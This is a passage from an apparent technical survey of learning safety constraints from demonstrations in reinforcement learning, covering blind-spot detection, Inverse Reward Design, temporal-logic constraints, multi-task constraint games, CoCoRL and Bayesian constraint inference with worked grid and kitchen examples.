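| Why the danger leaves no trace | Kitchen example | What the learner would need |
|---|---|---|
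| It was absent | The old kitchen had no gas hob | Experience of gas hobs, or a warning about them |
| It was present but never tempting | Making toast never brings the robot near the wine glasses | A task whose best route passes the glasses |
| The robot could not perceive it | Without a temperature sensor, a hot pan looks like a cold one | A better sensor, or help from someone who can tell |
| The constraint could not express it | The robot must wash its gripper after handling raw chicken and before touching the salad | A constraint that takes past events into account |

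The conditions given earlier for feasible cost functions imply that reaching into the cabinet of wine glasses has zero cost, the same as reaching into an empty cupboard.

### What a transferred hard constraint guarantees

Yue and colleagues state exactly which dangers a transferred constraint will block. In each task, they consider the actions that would earn more than that task's expert earns, and which must therefore break the constraint. The overlap between the two tasks is

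$$G=\{(s,a): A^{r}(s,a)>0 \text{ in the source}\}\;\cap\;\{(s,a): A^{r'}(s,a)>0 \text{ in the target}\},$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are the two reward functions and each advantage is relative to that task's own expert. They assume that $G$ is not empty. Their Lemma 5.2 then says that, under a hard constraint, the learned cost function keeps the agent from taking any action in $G$.

The expert declined each action in $G$ although it was tempting in the source task, so its learned cost is positive if the estimation error is small enough. A hard constraint rules out any action with positive cost, whatever the new task's reward or dynamics.

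This weak assumption brings only weak protection. If the target task has 20 tempting hazards and shares one of them with the source, the assumption holds but the lemma covers only that one. The agent may even be more likely to meet the other 19, since blocking one dangerous route can send it down another.

A hazard can also fall outside $G$ without having moved. In the nine-cell grid, the agent has a reason to enter a dangerous bottom-left cell only when the goal moves to the bottom row, so the lemma doesn't cover that hazard. Yue and colleagues kept the forbidden cells in place in their gridworld tests, so those successes are weak evidence about hazards outside the overlap.

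### States that look the same to the agent

A self-driving car trained in a simulator without ambulances may treat an ambulance as a large white car and keep driving when it should pull over. Many real situations look identical to such an agent. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) call an observation a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that produce it. Neither more practice in the simulator nor a new policy can solve this, because the agent needs to act differently in situations it can't tell apart, but it can learn when to ask for help.

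The agent learns which observations are unsafe from a limited number of labels supplied by an oracle, an expert who sees the real situation. An "acceptable" label doesn't prove that an observation is safe, because the next situation that looks the same to the agent may include an ambulance. If 5% of these situations do, there is still a 36% chance that 20 labels will all be "acceptable". A single "unacceptable" label, however, is enough to show that the observation is unsafe.

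The other kind of noise arises when the expert demonstrates the task without judging the agent's actions. The agent then has to treat every difference between its action and the expert's as a possible mistake, although both actions may be fine. If it assumed that every difference was a real mistake, it would mark many safe places as blind spots.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues clean up the labels with the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which is often used to combine answers from unreliable annotators. It first uses the average of each observation's labels to guess whether the observation is safe. From these guesses, it estimates how common blind spots are and how often safe and unsafe observations receive each label. It then revises the guesses using these estimates, and repeats both steps until the guesses stabilize. If the expert judges the agent's actions directly, the algorithm also uses the fact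 that safe observations never receive an "unacceptable" label.

A classifier then extends the results to unlabelled observations, producing a map of likely blind spots. Because blind spots are rare, the researchers repeat them in the training data, then adjust the classifier's threshold so that it flags a realistic number. The map can work only if blind spots correlate with something the agent perceives, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

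They tested the method in two games with a simulated expert. In Catcher, the agent learned to catch falling fruit, but in the target game some fruit was bad, and standing under it cost 100 points. In a version of Flappy Bird, flying high near copper pipes cost 100 points. The agent could perceive neither the type of fruit nor the pipe's material. When it reached an observation that the map marked as a blind spot, it asked the expert what to do. These are the Flappy Bird results with a lenient expert, who objected only to clearly bad actions:

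| How the agent decided when to ask | Reward | Share of steps on which it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asked | −316 | 0% |
| Map from demonstrations, with the expert reviewing each disagreement | −373 | 5% |
| Map from demonstrations alone | −186 | 23% |
| Map from corrections of the agent's own actions | −125 | 14% |
| Always asked | 13 | 100% |

With corrections, the agent closed 58% of the reward gap between never asking and always asking, while asking on only one step in seven. It did not close the other 42%, so the map missed many dangerous moments.

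Reviewing the disagreements removed false alarms but made the agent perform worse. A good expert flies low near copper pipes, so its demonstrations don't show what happens higher up. The review correctly marked the agent's first deviations as acceptable, so the agent stopped asking there, flew higher and reached states for which it had no labels. The agent did better with the unreviewed demonstrations because false alarms stopped it earlier.

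The maps' predictions of blind spots in Catcher show the same gap. On observations without labels, again with a lenient expert, corrections gave an F1 score of 0.52 (1 means no misses and no false alarms). Demonstrations gave 0.27 without the review and 0.15 with it. Labels from randomly chosen states gave at least 0.70, but nobody can put a real car into random situations for an expert to judge.

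An overseer who corrects the agent steers it away before it reaches the danger, so the agent gets few labels from the most dangerous states and may not ask for help if it starts a run near one. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues addressed this in a longer paper, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020), by estimating where the agent would have gone next and applying the expert's warning to those states. They also found that imperfect demonstrations could produce better maps than perfect ones, because a less skilled expert visits more varied states.

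### Rules about the order of events

Some dangers depend on what happened earlier, so a rule about single states and actions can't describe them. In a navigation task from *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025), an agent must keep out of blue areas until it has reached a green one. A constraint on single states must either always allow blue areas or always forbid them. If the demonstrations cross blue after reaching green, the constraint must allow blue areas, and the agent may enter too early. If the demonstrations never cross blue, the constraint may forbid blue areas even after the agent has reached green, which creates a spurious hazard.

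ILCL learns constraints written in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It alternates between two steps:

- A genetic algorithm combines and mutates formulas, looking for one that every demonstration satisfies and that as many as possible of the earlier agents' runs violate. It prefers short formulas.
- Reinforcement learning then trains a new agent under the best formula found, and this agent's runs go into the next search.

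To train the agent, Cho and colleagues add to the state a record of how far the run has progressed through the formula, such as whether the agent has reached green. The current state then contains everything needed to judge the next step. The search is useful when nobody knows which events to record, since an engineer who knew that reaching green mattered could have added the same record by hand and used an ordinary constraint.

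The experiments compared ILCL with three state-based methods, including those of Kim and colleagues and of Jang and colleagues, and with two imitation methods. The four simulated tasks were two kinds of navigation, wiping a surface, and sliding a peg into a shallow hole. In new environments, every state-based method broke the true constraint in more than 85.9% of runs. ILCL had the lowest violation rate in every task, but it still broke the constraint in 63.3% of runs on the peg task. The demonstrations for that task used holes tilted by at most 10°, while the tests used tilts of 45° and 90°.

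A run counts as a violation if it breaks the constraint at any moment, and Cho and colleagues found that most of ILCL's violations on the peg task were slight. They also blame the training procedure, which can accept small violations in exchange for reward. To separate errors in the formulas from errors in training, they took an example formula from each task and looked only at runs that obeyed it completely. These runs broke the true constraint 7.8% of the time on average, and 11.2% of the time on the peg task. This suggests that the formulas were better than the agents trained to follow them.

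Since Cho and colleagues chose tasks with rules about order, the comparison doesn't show that logical constraints are better in general. ILCL can also miss constraints, because its formulas are built from comparisons of one measurement with one number, such as "distance below 0.2". It couldn't express a speed limit that varies smoothly with distance unless someone supplied the right combination of the two as a measurement.

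### Treating a reward as evidence about its training environment

If a hazard never appeared in training, a robot can't tell how harmful it would have been, but it can infer that its training gave no information about this. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for rewards that people write by hand.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot whose designer expects it to meet only grass and dirt. She writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later comes across lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, and drives into it. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour everywhere she tested the robot, so her choice of reward is no evidence that lava is safe.

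Let $\tilde w$ be the weights in the designer's reward, $w^*$ the weights she really wants, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. The features $\phi(\xi)$ of a route $\xi$ count, for example, how many squares of each terrain it crosses. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\beta\;\mathbb E\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,\big|\,\xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big).$$

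The expectation is the true value of the routes that a robot with reward $\tilde w$ would take in training, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing a reward. The robot applies Bayes' rule to this model to get a probability distribution over $w^*$. No training route crosses lava, so the true weight on lava multiplies a count of zero and drops out. Seeing the designer's reward therefore leaves the robot exactly as unsure about lava as before, but makes its beliefs about grass and dirt more precise.

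Uncertainty alone doesn't change what the robot does. Suppose a shortcut crosses two squares of lava and saves six steps, each worth 1 point, and that the robot draws three plausible weights for lava: −10, 0 and 10. On average the lava costs nothing, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst of the plausible weights instead:

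$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\;\min_{w\in\{w_i\}}\;w^\top\phi(\xi).$$

In the worst case, the shortcut gains 6 points and loses 20, so the robot goes round.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested a cautious robot on random maps with 5% lava, after training on maps with only dirt and grass. The robot entered lava less often than one that took the designer's reward literally, even when it had no direct signal for lava and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot had to infer from these labels instead of the raw measurements, which made it harder to work out what it should be unsure about.

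In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. A reward based on either sensor fitted the training data, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. The same planning would make a robot avoid both the dry mats and the uncovered puddles in the earlier kitchen example.

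Worst-case planning also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. If the two unfamiliar squares held gold worth 10 points each, the robot would do the same calculation and forgo 26 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that the robot ask the designer. Their experiment could not measure this loss because it counted only runs that entered lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly.

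How cautious the robot becomes also depends on how it chooses the worst-case weights and which fixed reference it compares uncertain rewards with. Choosing the worst weights separately at every step is more pessimistic than choosing them once for the whole route, but it worked much more reliably in tests. It needs each terrain to be bad under at least one sample, whereas the other method needs a single sample under which all the terrains are bad. If the reference is the robot's starting place, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there. Average behaviour in training worked best as a reference, probably because the test maps still offered routes much like the old ones.

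The same reasoning applies to a learned constraint if the learner keeps a range of plausible constraints instead of a single one. For both rewards and constraints, the range must include something close to the truth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used rewards that are weighted sums of features, and they note that if the features were the colour values of the terrain, probably no such sum would describe the true reward well. The robot could then be confident in a wrong reward.

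### Filters that treat unfamiliar states as unsafe

The problem of absent hazards takes a new form in recent safety filters for robots with cameras. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter built on a world model, a neural network that compresses images into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. A classifier learns which compressed states are failures. The method then estimates the backward reachable tube using the model's predictions, so the robot can avoid failures that are hard to write as equations, such as spills.

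A learned model's predictions become unreliable outside its training data. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the model predicts that a robot will enter a failure region and then make an impossible jump to a safe state. A filter that relies on this prediction will allow the action. The paper warns that such filters can miss failures they were never trained on, and even some they were trained on.

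An obvious guard is to count high uncertainty as a failure in itself. If $u(z)$ is the model's uncertainty in state $z$ and $\tau$ is a threshold, the filter uses the larger failure set

$$\mathcal F'=\mathcal F\cup\{z: u(z)>\tau\}.$$

This protects the robot from a gas hob it has never seen, but it also forbids every unfamiliar state that is harmless. Suppose 40% of the states in a new kitchen look unfamiliar and 1% of all states are dangerous, all of them unfamiliar. The filter then flags every dangerous state, but 97.5% of the states it flags are safe. The tube makes this worse, because the robot must also avoid states from which it will inevitably enter an unfamiliar one. The heavy car from the earlier example, travelling at 20 metres per second, would have to start braking 50 metres before a harmless but unfamiliar patch of road.

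The guard also does little about the other three reasons for missing a danger. A hot pan looks as familiar as a cold one, and the wine glasses may have been in view throughout the source task. A robot that goes from the raw chicken to the salad passes only through familiar states. Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2020) similarly argue that a novelty detector needs features that distinguish new cases, and that an agent with blind spots lacks them.

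An earlier experiment by the same group measured how badly harmless novelty can mislead an agent. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) simulated a motorway on which a car could hand control to a human helper. The car had trained without ambulances and the helper had no experience with trucks, so each had to take over where the other was weak. The trees were green in training and red in the target task. When the method predicted the car's blind spots from every available feature, it treated red trees as a warning sign. Every state had red trees, so the helper drove the whole time and the car's training went unused.

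The full method avoids this by learning to predict the helper's actions from demonstrations. It keeps the new features that improve the prediction and drops any that repeat what the car already uses. It drops tree colour, which doesn't affect the helper's driving, but keeps ambulances. With enough demonstrations, the resulting division of control achieved about as much reward as the best possible one.

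This works only if the helper has encountered the danger. If no ambulance appears in the demonstrations, the features that detect ambulances can't improve any prediction, so the method discards them along with the features that detect trees.

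## Learning one constraint from demonstrations of many tasks

In the nine-cell grid, the expert's first demonstration went from left-middle to right-middle over the top. This proved that the centre was off limits but left the three bottom cells undecided, so eight constraints were possible. Suppose the same expert now goes from left-middle to bottom-middle in two steps, through bottom-left. Bottom-left and bottom-middle must both be safe, so only bottom-right is still undecided and two constraints remain possible.

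The expert would have revealed even more by taking the six-step detour over the top and down the right side. Bottom-right and bottom-middle would then have to be safe, and bottom-left would have to be off limits, since nothing else would explain why the expert declined the two-step route. That would leave only one possible constraint. By contrast, a hundred trips from top-left to right-middle along the top would leave all eight, because the expert would cross only cells already known to be safe and would not be declining a shorter route.

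### Why the learner should pool its evidence

Chou and colleagues posed the problem of learning a single constraint shared by several tasks. Their example was a self-driving car that must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going.

Learning a constraint from each task separately and then combining the results loses information. In the version of the grid with an extra column, the direct route crosses two unvisited cells, and the expert's trip along the top shows only that at least one of them must be unsafe. In another task, an expert walks straight down the second column and crosses the left cell of the two, so the right one must be the hazard. Proving this takes both demonstrations, because the trip down the column gives no information about the right cell by itself.

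### A game between policies and a shared constraint

Kim and colleagues developed a method that pools the evidence and works with neural networks. It requires the reward for every task and a class of candidate cost functions that contains the true one. The tasks may differ in their rewards but not in their dynamics or hazards. The method works as follows:

1. Discard every candidate under which any expert's total cost would exceed zero.
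2. Pick one of the remaining candidates and train a policy for each task that earns as much reward as possible at zero cost under that candidate.
3. Compare all the policies trained so far with the experts, and choose the candidate that charges the policies the most relative to the experts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then keep the candidate that does best on validation data.

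With $K$ tasks and episodes of $T$ steps, let $\pi_j^k$ be the policy trained for task $k$ in round $j$, and $\pi_E^k$ the expert for that task. Step 3 then chooses

$$c_{i+1}=\arg\max_{c}\;\frac{1}{TK}\sum_{j\le i}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_c(\pi_j^k)-J_c(\pi_E^k)\big]-R(c),$$

where $R$ is a regulariser that keeps the choice from swinging too far between rounds.

In the nine-cell grid with the two original demonstrations, the first policy for right-middle goes through the centre. Neither expert went there, so step 3 forbids it. The next policy can go along the top or the bottom, since both routes take equally long. If it goes along the bottom, it enters bottom-right, where no expert has been, and step 3 forbids that cell too. Step 3 doesn't forbid the other two bottom cells, because an expert visited them on the trip to bottom-middle. Pooling has removed most of the unnecessary caution, but a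 false hazard can remain wherever none of the experts went.

Repeated retraining made the learned constraint more accurate in a single-task test, where Kim and colleagues had a simulated ant learn a speed limit of 0.75. The learned limit was off by 0.249 after one round and by 0.006 after ten. They also adapted the method of Chou and colleagues, which estimates the constraint only once, and the adapted version was off by 0.246. The adaptation replaced the original sampling and integer programming, which would not scale to a robot with 30 state variables and episodes of over 1,000 steps. The comparison is therefore better evidence for repeated rounds than against the original method.

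Repetition also takes a lot of computation, as Zhang and colleagues note for methods of this kind. Each round here trains a policy for every task, under a constraint that may still miss hazards.

### When many tasks reveal the exact cost function

Kim and colleagues also give a condition for recovering the true cost function $c^*$ exactly. They treat an expert's occupancy measure $\rho$ as a list of numbers, one for each state and action. If each expert uses its whole cost allowance, so that its total cost is exactly zero, any two experts satisfy

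$$(\rho_1-\rho_2)\cdot c^*=0 .$$

The true cost function is therefore perpendicular to every difference between experts. The aim is to have enough different experts that only one possible direction remains for it.

The lemma requires as many experts as there are state-action pairs, which is 36 for the nine-cell grid and 400 for a ten-by-ten maze with four moves. Every expert must be optimal for its own task, and none may behave like a mixture of the others. Each must also take every available action at least occasionally.

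Hard constraints can't meet the last requirement, since an expert that tries everything must incur some cost if costs are never negative. The lemma is relevant to soft constraints because subtracting the allowance from each step's cost makes some costs negative.

Even then, the published lemma is slightly too strong. The entries of an occupancy measure always add up to 1, so a constant cost function is also perpendicular to every difference between occupancy measures. Requiring each expert's total cost to be zero rules out the constant function. Some ambiguity remains, of the kind that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe for rewards, but it doesn't change any policy's total cost unless the dynamics change.

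Kim and colleagues call their condition strong. A robot's learned constraint needs to be accurate only in the places where its tasks would otherwise lead it.

### A weaker guarantee for new tasks

They therefore assume that source and target tasks come at random from the same distribution. For a candidate $c$, let $V(c)$ be the average amount by which a policy trained under $c$ costs more than the expert, as measured by $c$. The learner estimates $V(c)$ from the $K$ tasks it has seen. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random samples can stray from its true value, the estimate is off by $\epsilon$ or more with probability at most

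$$2\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{2K\epsilon^2}{(2T)^2}\Big).$$

With many candidates, some estimate could be badly wrong by chance. To cover all $|\mathcal F|$ candidates at once, the proof multiplies this probability by $|\mathcal F|$. Keeping the result below $\delta$ requires

$$K\;\ge\;\frac{(2T)^2}{2\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal F|}{\delta}.$$

The number of candidate constraints has little effect on the number of tasks needed because it appears inside a logarithm. Doubling the grid from 9 cells to 18 raises the number of possible constraints from 512 to 262,144 but raises the number of tasks needed by only 63% at 95% confidence. Halving the error, however, requires four times as many tasks.

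With this many tasks and enough rounds, at least one candidate from the game leads to policies that, on average, exceed the experts' true cost by at most slightly more than $3\epsilon T$ and fall short of their reward by at most $2\epsilon T$. The theorem thus limits both missed dangers and excess caution. The loss of reward comes from the new tasks, at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of them, in which the learned constraint forbids what the expert would do.

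The bound is far too loose for planning how much data to collect. For four-step trips in the nine-cell grid, it requires about 2,000 tasks to estimate every $V(c)$ to within 0.4 with 95% confidence, although the grid has only 72 pairs of different start and goal cells. Even then, $3\epsilon T$ is 4.8, while a four-step trip can cost at most 4 if each step costs at most 1. Three well-chosen demonstrations would be enough: the original two, plus one from bottom-middle to right-middle to settle whether bottom-right is safe.

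The guarantee covers an average over tasks, so it also gives little assurance about rare ones. If one task in a thousand involves fetching the wine glasses, a robot could break them every time without raising its average cost much.

### The ant in the maze

Kim and colleagues tested pooling on a simulated ant in a maze. The ant could walk through the walls, but each step it took in them had a cost of 1. It started at the top left or bottom left, and each of ten tasks had its goal in a different cell of the rightmost column. The learner received expert data for all ten tasks.

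To keep training manageable, Kim and colleagues combined a route planner on a ten-by-ten grid with controllers that already knew how to move the ant in each direction. They then sampled 100,000 points from every cell and counted the cell as a wall if the constraint network's average output exceeded 0.5. The true maze had 36 wall cells and 64 open ones. The grids printed in the paper give these counts:

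| How the learner used the demonstrations | Open cells marked as walls | Goals the ant could not reach |
|---|---|---|
| One task only | 15 | 7 of 10 |
| Average of ten separate constraints | 16 | 6 of 10 |
| Maximum of ten separate constraints | 33 | 10 of 10 |
| One constraint from pooled data | 0 | 0 of 10 |

All four constraints included every true wall, so they differed only in unnecessary caution. Averaging did not help much because most experts never went near most of the goals. If nine networks forbid a goal cell and one allows it, the average still forbids it. Taking the maximum is worse because one mistaken network is enough to close a cell. The maximum even closed a cell in the only passage between the two sides of the maze, which every safe expert must have used.

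The paper does not report results for the opposite rule, which would forbid a cell only if all ten networks did. This is a more natural comparison for a hard constraint, because one safe visit should be enough to clear a cell. The rule would probably have removed many of the false walls. But the example with the extra column shows that combining the networks' verdicts is still no substitute for pooling the evidence behind them.

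Kim and colleagues say that pooling demonstrations from many tasks approximately recovered the true constraint. Across three random seeds, the plotted overlap between the learned and true walls was roughly 0.9 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The policies matched the experts' reward and safety after one round.

However, the experiment tested those policies only on the ten tasks that supplied the demonstrations. If the recovered walls are right, the ant should also be able to pursue any new goal in the maze safely, but the experiment tested this only indirectly. As in the earlier test with the Point robot, the constraint also used only position, so it could depend on few incidental features.

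### When the class of constraints is wrong

In the earlier tests on rules about the order of events, no candidate was correct, and the game was among the state-based methods that usually broke the rule in new environments. It had the relevant measurements, because Cho and colleagues gave every method the features that the true rule used. In wiping and peg insertion, the game earned high rewards only by ignoring the rule, even in the training environments.

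Cho and colleagues' method, ILCL, uses the same game, alternating between policies and constraints, but represents constraints as temporal-logic formulas instead of cost functions. It was more successful, so the alternation was not the main problem. Yang and Sibai also used the multi-task method to learn the constraints underlying their safety filters.

### Permitting only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour

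CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), by Lindner and colleagues, learns from safe demonstrations whose rewards may differ and may all be unknown. It infers which behaviour must be allowed rather than which is forbidden.

Suppose that a list of features $\phi(s,a)$ describes each step and that every cost is a weighted sum of those features. Let $f(\pi)$ be the discounted total of each feature under a policy. Given demonstrations $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$, CoCoRL permits the set

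$$\mathcal S=\Big\{\pi:\; f(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i f(\pi_i),\;\; \alpha_i\ge 0,\;\; \sum_i\alpha_i=1\Big\}.$$

The safety theorem states that every policy in this set satisfies the true constraints. If $w$ contains the unknown weights of a cost and $d$ is its unknown threshold, then

$$w\cdot f(\pi)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,\big(w\cdot f(\pi_i)\big)\;\le\;\sum_i\alpha_i\,d=d .$$

The demonstrators need only be safe, not optimal, and the same argument covers any number of constraints at once.

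Suppose a household robot's trips are described by two features, bumps into furniture and steps on wet floor. One demonstrator averages 0.1 bumps and no wet steps per trip, another averages no bumps and 2 wet steps, and a third has neither. A new route with 0.04 bumps and 1 wet step is a weighted average of these three, so CoCoRL allows it even if nobody has taken that route. CoCoRL rejects a route with 0.08 bumps and 1.5 wet steps because no weighted average of the three gives those values.

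That rejection is unnecessary if the true rule sets separate limits of 0.1 bumps and 2 wet steps, because the route satisfies both. But the true rule might instead require that bumps divided by 0.1 plus wet steps divided by 2 total at most 1. All three demonstrators satisfy that rule, but the rejected route breaks it with a total of 1.55.

For any policy outside the set, some flat boundary separates it from the demonstrations, and the true constraint could lie along that boundary. Lindner and colleagues use this to prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

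Without the third demonstrator, the permitted set contains only mixtures of the other two, so it excludes a robot that never bumps into anything and never steps on wet floor. It would be reasonable to assume that less of a hazard is never worse. If all the cost weights are known to be non-negative, the learner could safely add to the permitted set any policy with no more of each hazard than a policy already in it.

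### How quickly the permitted set grows

The permitted set can be very restrictive at first, but Lindner and colleagues prove that the reward lost by staying inside it tends to zero as demonstrations accumulate. Unlike the safety theorem, this result requires that the demonstrators be optimal or nearly optimal, and that the new task's reward come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards.

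With optimal demonstrators, the reason is that the true safe set has a limited number of corners, and some corner is always among the best policies for a new reward. Assume that every demonstrator picks a corner. The learner then loses reward only if the new task's best corner has not yet appeared in the data. If there are $v$ corners and $n$ demonstrations, the chance of this is at most

$$\sum_{j=1}^{v}p_j(1-p_j)^n\;\le\;\frac{v}{e\,n},$$

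where $p_j$ is the probability that a random task has its best policy at corner $j$. A safe set shaped like a box in four features has 16 corners, so after 200 demonstrations the chance is at most 3%. A box in 20 features has about a million corners, and the same 200 demonstrations give no useful bound. A short list of features therefore makes CoCoRL much less cautious.

In practice, the learner must estimate each demonstrator's features from a limited number of recorded trips. Another theorem shows that, with enough recordings, the resulting policies will very likely not exceed the true limits by more than a chosen margin.

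### Driving through an intersection

Lindner and colleagues tested transfer at a simulated intersection, with about 200 demonstrations and five random seeds. In one experiment, described earlier, the car had to drive straight on after demonstrations of left and right turns. In another, the demonstrations came from traffic with defensive drivers, and the car then had to drive among aggressive ones. CoCoRL's policies drove safely in both cases, whereas shared penalties often produced unsafe policies.

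Driving straight on could count as a mixture of left and right turns because the permitted set used only four features, all describing hazards such as speeding or driving too close to another car. If the features had also recorded which exit the car took, no mixture of turns would have led to the exit straight ahead, and CoCoRL would have rejected every useful policy.

The safety theorem also explains the success with aggressive drivers. The limits apply to feature totals, so a policy that stays within them is safe under any dynamics, as long as the same features and limits still define the constraint. But the learner must measure those totals in the new traffic, which requires a simulator or risky test drives.

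When the search found no policy in the permitted set, the car stood still, which avoids violations but doesn't get it across the intersection.

### Whether CoCoRL can generalise

Kim and colleagues call CoCoRL elegant but argue that it makes the learner replay what the experts did, so it cannot generalise meaningfully and may do very badly on a new task. However, their own method requires the experts' rewards and a class of constraints that contains the true one, while CoCoRL needs neither.

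The criticism is right if the features are detailed. Suppose the features in the nine-cell grid record the time spent in each cell, and the robot must go from left-middle to top-middle and wait there. Experts have safely crossed every cell on the route. But none of them stopped in top-middle, so no mixture of demonstrations spends as much time there as the robot would, and CoCoRL rejects the route. Rejecting it makes sense only if the rule might limit the time spent in a cell. The multi-task game would allow the route.

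The criticism is too strong when there are only a few hazard features, as at the intersection, because CoCoRL can then permit routes that nobody demonstrated. However, a short list of features is an assumption about the constraint, so CoCoRL still depends partly on having a correct class. Suppose the rule is to visit green before blue, but the features only count visits to each. A robot that visits them in the wrong order can have the same undiscounted totals as a safe demonstrator, and CoCoRL would then permit an unsafe policy because the assumption behind its theorem is false.

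### A target task unlike the source tasks

Suppose that bottom-right is dangerous in the nine-cell grid, and that after the two original demonstrations the robot must go from bottom-middle to right-middle. The safe route takes six steps, and the dangerous one takes two. The robot takes the safe route if the game ended with the larger of the two remaining constraints, but enters the hazard if it ended with the smaller one. The guarantee for new tasks doesn't rule out the dangerous route, because it requires the new task to come from the same distribution as the old ones, and the source data contained nothing like this task.

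CoCoRL with one feature per cell rejects both routes and leaves the robot where it is. It avoids the danger, but it also fails at a task it could have completed safely. Its safety theorem makes no assumption about how the new task relates to the old ones, whereas its guarantee about reward does make such an assumption.

How CoCoRL performs in a new kitchen depends on what its features describe. If a feature counts impacts on glass, CoCoRL can let the robot reach into the cabinet of wine glasses as long as it touches nothing, even though no source task involved the cabinet. The game's network may assign the cabinet any cost, because neither the experts nor the trained policies went there. But if the new kitchen has a gas hob and no feature detects flames, CoCoRL will miss the hob too.

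### Tasks that share a misleading feature

Neither paper tested tasks in which a harmless feature accompanied every hazard, like the yellow mats that covered every wet patch in the earlier kitchen. More tasks in that kitchen would not help the game distinguish mats from water. The theorem about new tasks could still hold, since it covers only further tasks of the same kind. But in another kitchen, the robot could walk through an uncovered puddle.

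CoCoRL handles this case more safely. If every demonstrator avoided both water and mats, each has a total of zero for both features, so CoCoRL rejects any policy that steps on either one. The robot avoids dry mats unnecessarily, but it also avoids uncovered puddles. If the features include mats but not moisture, however, an uncovered puddle has the same feature values as ordinary dry floor, and CoCoRL lets the robot cross it.

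A single task from a different kitchen could resolve the ambiguity for the game. If an expert there walks over a dry mat, step 1 discards every non-negative cost function that penalizes mats, so the whole penalty must be on water. After the same trip, CoCoRL permits one mat per trip but still rejects a route that crosses two, because the true rule might limit the number of mats.

Demonstrations that vary in one respect don't necessarily vary in another. Demonstrations from many kitchens would let the learner distinguish mats from water, but if they all came from the same robot, the learned constraint could still include that robot's braking distance.

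## Constraint sets that carry their uncertainty

The multi-task game returns a single constraint even when several fit the demonstrations, so a robot's safety can depend on an arbitrary choice among them. A learner can instead keep every constraint that fits and give each a probability. It can then calculate how likely any route is to be safe, including routes no expert has taken.

### How one trip changes the risk

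Suppose the learner has seen only the first demonstration in the nine-cell grid, the trip over the top that did not settle whether the bottom cells are safe. Suppose also that it starts by giving each bottom cell an independent 10% chance of being dangerous and assumes that the expert picks at random between equally short safe routes.

All three bottom cells are safe with probability $0.9^3=0.729$, and then the expert goes over the top half the time. If any of the three is dangerous, the top is the only four-step route left, so the expert always takes it. The overall probability of seeing the top route is therefore

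$$0.729\times0.5+0.271\times1=0.6355 .$$

Bayes' rule then gives the new risk for bottom-left:

$$P(\text{bottom-left dangerous}\mid\text{top route})=\frac{0.1\times1}{0.6355}\approx0.157 .$$

A robot sent to fetch something from bottom-left refuses to go if it accepts risks of up to 10%, but goes if it accepts risks of up to 20%. Its data and beliefs are the same in both cases, so the decision depends only on the threshold.

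More trips over the top raise the risk to 22.1% after two and 36.8% after ten, but never above 36.9%, because they don't show which cell blocks the bottom row. A single trip along the bottom would reduce the risk to zero.

A learner that kept only the most probable constraint would miss all this. After one trip, that constraint, which has a probability of 57.4%, forbids only the centre and treats bottom-left as safe.

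### Beyond eight constraints

Listing every constraint is impossible on a grid of 100 cells, which has $2^{100}$ of them. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, draw samples from the distribution instead. Each sample consists of a set of forbidden states $C$ and a penalty weight $\lambda$. As Liu and colleagues present the method, the probability of a sample given the demonstrations $\mathcal D$ is

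$$p(C,\lambda\mid\mathcal D)\;\propto\;p(C,\lambda)\prod_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D}e^{\,Q_{C,\lambda}(s,a)-V_{C,\lambda}(s)} .$$

The exponential is the probability that an expert under this constraint chooses action $a$ in state $s$, according to the causal-entropy model described earlier. The share of samples that forbid a state estimates the probability that the state is forbidden.

Because the formula multiplies the probabilities of single choices, the learner doesn't need complete trajectories. Papadimitriou and colleagues list this as an advantage, along with the ability to learn from imperfect experts and in environments with random outcomes. They report that their method produces more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods.

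In Liu and colleagues' method, each run starts from the distribution the previous run produced. This is correct when every run uses new demonstrations, but feeding in the same trip over the top twice would give bottom-left a risk of 22.1%, as if the expert had made two trips.

Liu and colleagues also note that sampling whole constraint sets is impractical when states are continuous. The variational method mentioned earlier avoids this by having a neural network output a separate distribution for each state and action. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) instead reduces computation by learning from groups of demonstrations that a person has ranked, so it doesn't have to compute a new policy for every candidate constraint.

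### Randomness and ignorance

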